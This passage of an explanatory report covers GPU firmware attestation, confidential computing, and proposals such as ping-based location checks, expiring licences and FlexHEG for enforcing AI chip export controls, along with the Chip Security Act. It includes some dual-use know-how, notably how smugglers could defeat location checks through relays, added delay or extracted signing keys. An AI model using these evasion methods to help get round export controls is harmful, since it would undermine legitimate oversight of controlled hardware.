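| Intel's quoting enclave, which signs the processor's reports | It rebuilt the program from Intel's public source and got the same hash |
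| The customer's own Linux boot image | It predicted at least one of the boot measurements exactly |
| The virtual machine's first firmware, supplied by Google | It reproduced the hash from Google's signed file, but Google does not publish the source |
| The TDX module, Intel's software that isolates virtual machines | It could not rebuild the module, and called the hash a "black-box value" |

The report has a field for the signer of the TDX module, but it was empty on these machines, so a customer couldn't confirm the signer from the report. Intel told CENSUS that this is expected when Intel is the signer.

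CENSUS also found that Intel's certification service can derive the private key that certifies a processor's reports, the same key that the TEE.fail researchers extracted from a server's memory traffic. Intel could therefore sign a false report for any processor without physical access to it. CENSUS considers this unlikely, but a customer who worries that a government might compel Intel to do it can't rule it out by checking signatures.

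Intel's verification service, Trust Authority, adds another dependency, because a customer who accepts its result without comparing it to the original report is trusting the service instead of the hardware. CENSUS found an accidental bug in the service during its tests and reported it to Intel. CENSUS argues that such errors can undermine attestation if customers don't check the results themselves.

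### Audits, rebuilds and customer-run verifiers

If outsiders can't read the firmware, a vendor can let an independent reviewer read it for them. The Open Compute Project started the Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement (S.A.F.E.) programme for this in 2023. NCC Group explains that a review begins with a threat model and ends with a short published report, and that reviewers also assess later changes to the firmware. According to Microsoft, AMD was one of the first companies to try publishing such a report, for its Instinct MI300X GPUs.

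The public learns little from these documents. IOActive's *OCP S.A.F.E. Cybersecurity Services* (2026) describes a confidential full report for the vendor and a signed short report for publication. NCC Group stresses that S.A.F.E. reviews have no pass or fail result, so a published report shows that a review took place, but customers have to read it to learn what remains unfixed. Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture* describes a newer companion standard, released in January 2026, that sets requirements for each type of device.

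IOActive's broadest scope includes physical attacks such as fault injection, the method Kate used. An audit limited to source code would not have found her attack, so buyers should check the audit's scope before relying on its report.

Audits also complicate fast patching. If a vendor issues firmware every month and a review of the changes takes three weeks, an operator has to choose between running an unreviewed release and keeping a known flaw for three more weeks.

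Reproducible builds let outsiders do part of the checking. The vendor publishes its source code and exact build instructions, and anyone can compile the code and compare the result with the signed file. Their build tools have to match the vendor's exactly. CENSUS noticed that one of Intel's build scripts reuses an old build environment if it finds one, which can change the output. A successful rebuild shows that the hash corresponds to the published source code, but someone still has to check that code for flaws. NVIDIA distributes most of its GPU firmware only in compiled form, so customers can't do this for an H100.

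Customers can compare a GPU's evidence with the reference values themselves. Google Cloud describes an open-source tool that collects the evidence in one step and verifies it in another, so a customer can choose the nonce and verify the evidence on its own computer. NVIDIA rates its hosted verification service as more secure than either alternative that customers run. The hosted service is a reasonable choice for a customer mainly worried about the cloud provider. A customer that wants to rely less on NVIDIA should do the comparison itself, although the reference values still come from NVIDIA.

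### When the vendor's services are unreachable

| Arrangement | Who compares the hashes | If NVIDIA's services are unreachable |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's hosted service | NVIDIA | No result |
| Local verifier | The customer | No result, unless the customer has saved the reference files and certificate status |
| Trust Outpost | The customer | Verification can continue from saved data |

NVIDIA's local verifier depends on the same online services as Intel's, according to *Attestation using Local Verifier*. Trust Outpost, described in NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation*, stores the reference files and certificate status at the customer's site and suits networks with no internet connection. Customers need an agreement with NVIDIA to get it.

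NVIDIA's *OCSP Client* documents a function that saves each certificate status response for a period the customer sets. With a 24-hour period, attestation can survive a day's outage, but a GPU whose certificate NVIDIA revokes may keep passing for up to a day. The feature request *Enclave key generation + OIDC discovery for NRAS* asks NVIDIA to recommend a period and explain who should control the saved data, since an operator who controls it could keep presenting an old response.

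Outages are most disruptive during an update. When the last group in the rollout restarts, 750 servers need new attestations at about the same time, and Intel warns that NVIDIA's hosted service may slow requests without an access key. NVIDIA had announced that its attestation services would require keys from 15 August 2025. Ten days before that date, it changed how its certificate-status service accepts keys, which broke compatibility with older software. An operator with an outdated verifier could have lost attestation even if its GPUs had not changed.

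NVIDIA's hosted service returns different error codes for an unreachable certificate service, a missing reference file and an invalid signature, so software can distinguish an outage from a bad report. However, an attacker who controls the network can cause an outage, and the software can't distinguish this from an accidental one. A cautious policy would hold new jobs until attestation works again and let running jobs continue for a limited time.

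The customer's own services can fail as well. CENSUS describes a design in which an outside key service releases the disk's decryption key after attestation, so a network failure can stop the workload from starting. The virtual machine can instead keep the key in its virtual TPM, which needs no network, but then the customer can't withdraw the key remotely if the machine is compromised.

### What exposed monitoring reveals

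Operators need to know which version each server runs, but attackers can use the same information to find servers that haven't been patched. Help Net Security's *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* reports on scans by the security company Lava between March and May 2026. Lava found more than 2,000 servers where anyone on the internet could read data from NVIDIA's GPU monitoring software, DCGM Exporter, without a password. Together, these servers listed more than 12,000 GPUs, including H100s and B300s.

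Another monitoring program, Node Exporter, exposed more about firmware. Lava found 12,096 public hosts that showed the models and firmware versions of their network adapters, and some also showed details of the server's start-up firmware. One page was enough to identify a Dell PowerEdge XE9680, its operating system and its firmware versions, so an attacker would not have to risk probing the server.

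DCGM Exporter also had a flaw, CVE-2026-47483, which let outsiders crash it and leave the operator without GPU health data. NVIDIA published a security bulletin in July 2026, and version 4.8.2 or later addresses the flaw. Lava's researcher advises keeping these programs on a private network, which may be the customer's job on rented servers. The cloud company Voltage Park had the largest group of exposed hosts and said its customers had installed most of the Node Exporters and all of the DCGM Exporters.

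## Using firmware to control where and how AI chips are used

Operators attest their own fleets because they want accurate results. An export regulator would be checking GPUs whose owners may have smuggled them, and who would gain by faking the results or not responding. The United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 of these chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

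Several proposals would use device keys and signed firmware to enforce rules about where and how AI chips are used. A chip might prove roughly where it is, run only with a current licence, or limit what its owner can compute. Each added control gives the firmware's signer more power over a machine that someone else has paid for.

### Distance from a reply time

Ping-based location verification measures how long a chip takes to answer a message. As with the server that Alpay and Alpay located from network delay, the speed of signals in fibre (about 200,000 km per second) limits how far away the chip can be:

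distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time / 2

A reply after 10 milliseconds gives 200,000 × 0.010 / 2 = 1,000 km, which is the farthest the chip can be from the server that asked. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes the exchange, which uses "landmark" servers in known places:

1. The landmark sends the chip a random challenge, which serves as a nonce, and starts timing.
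2. The chip signs the challenge with a private key that no other chip has, and returns the signature.
3. The landmark stops timing and checks the signature.

The landmark can repeat the test and keep the shortest time, because congestion only adds delay. If several landmarks run the test, the chip must be inside all the resulting circles.

Suppose an exporter's records place a GPU in Singapore, roughly 2,000 km from the nearest part of China. If the GPU replies to a landmark server in Singapore within 10 ms, it cannot be in China, because a reply from there would take at least 20 ms. A reply after 25 ms is inconclusive, since the GPU might be in China or in Singapore on a slow network. Chips near a border need closer landmarks. A GPU in a data centre 150 km from China would have to reply to a landmark beside it within 1.5 ms to show that it is outside China.

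Radio and satellite links carry signals at nearly 300,000 km per second, so a cautious verifier would take a 10 ms round trip to mean that the chip is at most 1,500 km away. The measured time includes the time the chip takes to sign its response, so a chip that needs 5 ms to sign adds about 750 km to that limit.

### Delays, relays, silence and stolen keys

Without a signature, any computer in Singapore could answer on behalf of a GPU in Shanghai. The signing key must also stay inside the chip, because the owner controls the host and everything stored on it.

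An owner can delay a chip's reply but cannot make it arrive sooner than physics allows, so added delay only widens the circles within which the chip could be. Delay can do more harm to methods that combine all the measured distances into a single most likely position, because a smuggler could shift the estimate by slowing the replies to chosen landmarks.

A smuggler could also relay each challenge from a computer in Singapore to a GPU in China. The extra distance delays the reply, so this works only if the verifier has set a loose time limit. *5G CATS* (2026), a proposal for checking chips over mobile networks, estimates that each millisecond of slack allows about 100 km of hidden fibre. On ordinary 5G, replies that were not relayed varied from about 27 to 57 ms, because the network's scheduler decides when a device may transmit. A limit above 57 ms therefore gives the fastest replies about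 30 ms of slack, enough to hide a relay of about 3,000 km. A low-latency 5G service cut the variation to 2.60 ms in simulation, and the system then rejected every attempt to relay over 300 km.

A chip that doesn't respond to the verifier may have been smuggled, but it may also be broken, switched off or behind a firewall. A missing response is therefore a reason to investigate and only weak evidence of smuggling.

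Someone who extracts a chip's key can defeat the location check by putting the key on a cheap computer in Singapore, for example, which then gives fast, correctly signed answers while the GPU works in Shanghai. *TEE.fail* did something similar with an Intel processor's key, but nobody has published an extraction of an H100's key. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) proposes also identifying the chip by its physical characteristics, which would be harder to copy to another machine than a key.

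Even a perfect location check does not show who is using the chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore that might serve an American company's regional customers or a training cluster run by an intermediary with ties to China. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued separate rules on remote access. These rules require a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, according to Martin (2026) in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*.

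### The CSET study and the cost of checking

Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, published a comparison of location methods in October 2026. Tavenner's interview with Feldgoise describes five: physical inspections, inspections by mail, inspections by video, inventory software, and geolocation, which includes satellite positioning and pings. The researchers asked whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. The others fell short on security, and some also on accuracy or verifiability.

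They then simulated more than 10 million scenarios and estimated how many diverted chips inspections and pings would each detect per dollar. Inspections didn't beat pings in any scenario. That result is strong within the model, but all the scenarios share its assumptions about how smugglers behave. Feldgoise also says that pings have serious limitations, and that nobody can know how much smuggling they would deter. CSET recommends letting companies use any method that meets the criteria at first, and following up suspicious results with inspections.

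Outside estimates of the cost are low. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* puts the firmware update at perhaps under $1 million, and the landmarks at 100 to 500 servers costing about $25,000 a year each. The network would therefore cost between

100 × $25,000 = $2.5 million and 500 × $25,000 = $12.5 million a year

El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) reports that in October 2026 US authorities arrested a man accused of sending GPU servers worth more than $300 million to China with paperwork naming Malaysia and Singapore. The larger network would cost about 4% of that alleged shipment's value each year, not including investigators to follow up the alerts.

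A former Intel firmware engineer quoted in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* thinks a firmware update would be enough to add location verification. This matters for chips already sold, because their hardware can't be redesigned. But the owner has to install the update, and a smuggler won't. Only rollback protection could stop an H100 from loading the old firmware with the old driver. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) judges that the H100's rollback protection is probably not secure enough, and that new chips might therefore be necessary.

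An update would still help investigators narrow their search. If 95 of 100 buyers install it and their chips respond from the right places, investigators can start with the other five. To do this, they need a record of who bought each chip and where it should be. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early study of the method by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommends a central registry for this reason.

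### NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence

NVIDIA already sells GPUs that can support such a scheme. Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (December 2025) reported that the company had built an optional software update that could indicate which country a chip was in, using the GPUs' confidential computing features. The product, Fleet Intelligence, monitors more than 100,000 GPUs, according to Martin. On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA said it would require neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out GPUs) outside the United States to use it.

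Fleet Intelligence runs as an agent on the customer's host and sends data to NVIDIA's service. According to NVIDIA, it supports attestation on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin GPUs but not on Hopper, even though NVIDIA's other tools can attest the H100, a Hopper GPU. On Hopper, the location data therefore comes from software on a machine the owner controls, so the owner could alter it. That data is adequate for a neocloud that wants to stay on good terms with NVIDIA, but it is poor evidence against one that is smuggling chips.

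### The Chip Security Act

Representative Bill Huizenga and seven original cosponsors introduced the Chip Security Act in the US House in May 2025, and Senator Tom Cotton introduced a version in the Senate. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised text 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to The Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*.

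The March text would direct the Commerce Department to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the definition, which covers software, firmware, hardware and physical measures. The definition also includes periodic audits at the customer's site and location verification using techniques that are feasible when the Act becomes law. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report, also lists attestations by the company, meaning its own statements rather than signed measurements.

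Commerce would choose among these options, so the Act could take effect without any change to GPU firmware. The Act also appears not to cover a chip exported in 2024 that stays in the same data centre, since nobody would be exporting or transferring it.

| Requirement | May 2025 version | March 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Exported chips have a basic mechanism | Within 180 days of enactment | Within 1 year |
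| Companies must report failed checks and tampering | Within 180 days | Final rule within 1 year |
| Commerce assesses stronger mechanisms | Within 1 year | Within 2 years |
| Commerce requires the stronger mechanisms | Mandatory if it finds them appropriate | Optional, within 2 years of the assessment |

If the Act became law in December 2026, the basic mechanisms could arrive as late as December 2027 and the stronger ones around the end of 2030. Rehman, who has no legal background, points out that Commerce could move faster. Rehman also objects to the word "periodic", because an owner who knows the date of an audit can move chips in or out beforehand. The text permits but doesn't require Commerce to keep a record of every exported chip's location and user. Without a record of this kind, a regulator would have nothing to compare a ping with.

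Support for the Act grew in November, when Congress turned its attention to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based NVIDIA customer accused of helping restricted chips reach China (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval that leaders needed to attach the Act to the annual defence bill. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, cites people familiar with the talks who said that the Act had changed little. Negotiators had not yet released the final text, so the details could still differ from the March version. Eastland describes the Act as requiring location tracking or inventory monitoring, which suggests that Commerce will keep its choice of methods. Congress still has to pass the defence bill, which it has done every year for half a century.

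### Licences and remote shutdown

A location report only informs investigators, who then have to find the chip. Some proposals go further and have the chip enforce location restrictions itself. Kellerman, in *This Chip will Self-Destruct*, discusses a plan by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang in which a chip would switch itself off or limit its functions if it detected that it was in an unauthorised area.

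Another approach, offline licensing, has the chip work only for as long as a signed licence allows:

1. The regulator or maker signs a licence naming one chip, a serial number for the licence, and an amount of computing.
2. The chip's firmware checks the signature and refuses any licence with a serial number it has already used.
3. The firmware counts the work done and stops the chip when it reaches the limit.
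4. The owner obtains the next licence, which can arrive as a file and needs no permanent network connection.

If a licence limits the amount of work a chip can do instead of expiring on a set date, the chip doesn't need a trustworthy clock. This works only if the owner can't reset the counter or load older firmware that doesn't check for a licence. A related proposal, the fixed set, would let chips communicate at high speed only within an approved group, so that a smuggler with ten thousand separate GPUs can't join them into one training cluster.

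The penalty for a failed check needs care. If a chip erases its key after one late reply, honest owners lose chips. Suppose the verifier sets its limit so that an honest chip fails one check in 1,000, and checks every hour. The chance that the chip loses its key within 30 days is

1 − 0.999⁷²⁰ ≈ 0.51

*5G CATS* replaces erasure with short execution leases. A chip that misses a check stops computing until it passes the next one, and its keys stay intact. With the same numbers, an honest owner would lose about one hour in 1,000. The system also uses the pattern of misses over time to distinguish a chip with an occasional bad connection from one behind a relay.

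The length of a licence determines how much power its issuer has. If licences last 30 days, a stolen GPU stops working within a month, and so do all the GPUs in a country that the issuer stops serving. With one-hour licences, a stolen GPU stops working much sooner, but an hour's outage at the issuer could halt every data centre that depends on it.

The Chip Security Act doesn't require any of this. It says that nobody may read it as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". *The Chip Security Act*, by the advocacy group CAIS Action Fund, quotes this sentence and says that the Act forbids kill switches, but a company could still add one voluntarily, and Congress could require one later. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, plans a stricter bill in 2027 under which advanced GPUs would need a licence to operate, verified before they could connect.

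### FlexHEG and who signs its updates

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) would let governments and companies agree on rules and change them later without replacing the chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), a report for the British research funding agency ARIA, introduces the idea. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a powerful AI chip inside a tamper-proof enclosure with a small supervisor processor, which monitors every instruction and data transfer. The supervisor could count the arithmetic operations in a training run, block the run at an agreed limit, or prove to an outsider, without revealing the model, that the owner followed the rules.

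No such product exists. If one did, adding location checks would probably take less than a year, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. But a strong enough FlexHEG would make the checks unnecessary, because its rules would apply wherever the chip was.

Today NVIDIA alone signs its GPUs' firmware. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes allowing an update only if enough stakeholders, named in advance, have approved it. This would extend the joint signing described earlier to governments. Suppose five parties hold keys: the maker, the owner's government, two other governments and an international body. If an update needs four signatures, any two parties can block it, even if it is an urgent security fix. If it needs three, any three can impose a rule on the other two. Different updates could have different thresholds,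 such as three signatures for a bug fix and all five for a new restriction. However, someone would have to classify each update, and a restriction could be hidden in a bug fix.

An update could also change the rules for accepting later updates. If three parties could lower the threshold to one signature, they would need to agree only once, so changing the voting rule should require at least as many signatures as any other update.

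The design must also be free of hidden surveillance, hidden controls and deliberate flaws, and third parties must be able to confirm this. Current GPUs fall well short of that standard.

### What each side argues

Supporters of the Chip Security Act argue that the US agency that enforces export controls is too small to follow every chip, and that pings are a cheap way to decide where to look. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* concedes that owners can fool software or firmware checks more easily than tamper-proof hardware, but argues that a smuggled data centre would have to fake the location of thousands of chips. This argument is good if each chip takes separate work, as extracting a key probably would, but much weaker if one software flaw works on every chip of a model.

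The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes NVIDIA, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster told MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA's representatives had said in private, "yeah, of course we can do this." According to Newsroom America, they put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment, so the account rests on Foster's recollection. NVIDIA's own product partly supports his account, since the company can collect locations from customers who cooperate. Nobody has shown that the method works against a determined smuggler, however, so a location check could be easy to build and still be untested in that sense.

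On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip whose performance NVIDIA had reduced to comply with US export rules. The regulator cited American proposals for tracking chips but published no technical evidence. NVIDIA has strongly denied that its chips have backdoors, according to LexisNexis' *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*. That August the company said, "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." NVIDIA says the same of its Fleet Intelligence software, which only observes GPUs and so can't switch off one that NVIDIA finds in China, according to 3DTested's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*.

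Nobody has published evidence that the H20 has a backdoor, and a proposal in Congress isn't evidence that a chip already on sale has one. NVIDIA denies that the H20 has a backdoor but can't easily prove this, because the firmware is mostly closed and a future update could add one even if the current version has none.

American allies have similar worries. Kellerman argues that tracking and disabling chips would transfer enormous power to the United States, and compares GPUs with the F-35 fighter. The F-35 has no kill switch, but it depends on American software updates, maintenance and intelligence that Washington could withhold. The US government could also subpoena NVIDIA for location data that customers had supplied for another purpose. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* asks whether built-in controls would preserve global trust in US technology. If they didn't, some foreign buyers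 might choose other suppliers, whose chips would carry no American controls.

### Abuse by the signer and removal by the owner

Critics of these proposals often claim that whoever signs the rules can abuse them and that chip owners will remove them. How true each claim is depends on what the mechanism can do.

| Mechanism | How its signer could abuse it | How an owner could escape it |
|---|---|---|
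| Signed location reply | Follow a customer's purchases and expansion | Stay offline, or steal the key |
| Expiring licence | Refuse to renew licences for a rival or a country | Reset the counter, or run older firmware |
| Fixed set of chips | Stop a customer from enlarging a cluster | Bypass the firmware that checks the other chips |
| FlexHEG | Impose new rules, if enough stakeholders agree | Open the enclosure without triggering its defences |

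NVIDIA, or a government that compels it, can already sign firmware that disables a GPU. But someone has to install that firmware, so an operator who hears of a harmful release can keep the old version. Firmware that requires expiring licences removes this protection, because the signer can disable the GPU by refusing the next licence, and keeping the installed version no longer helps. A small new firmware feature can therefore shift a lot of power to the signer, even though NVIDIA already held the signing key.

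There is strong evidence that owners can remove a chip's limits, but it comes from older chips. Owners removed NVIDIA's limits from its CMP 170HX mining cards with software and with a soldering iron, about five years after the cards went on sale. Five years of protection might be enough for an export rule, since a chip loses much of its value in that time. But NVIDIA had a commercial reason to protect those limits, and the owners who removed them were hobbyists and academics. A state that wanted to unlock 10,000 smuggled GPUs could spend far more and wouldn't publish its method.

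The two claims are also in tension. A signer can do little harm with a lock that owners can easily remove, but every improvement that makes the lock harder for smugglers to remove also leaves honest owners with fewer ways to resist an abusive order. Requiring several signatures can limit the signer without helping smugglers, provided the other signatories can read the code they approve. If a GPU's maker publishes only compiled firmware, they would be approving a hash without being able to read the source code.
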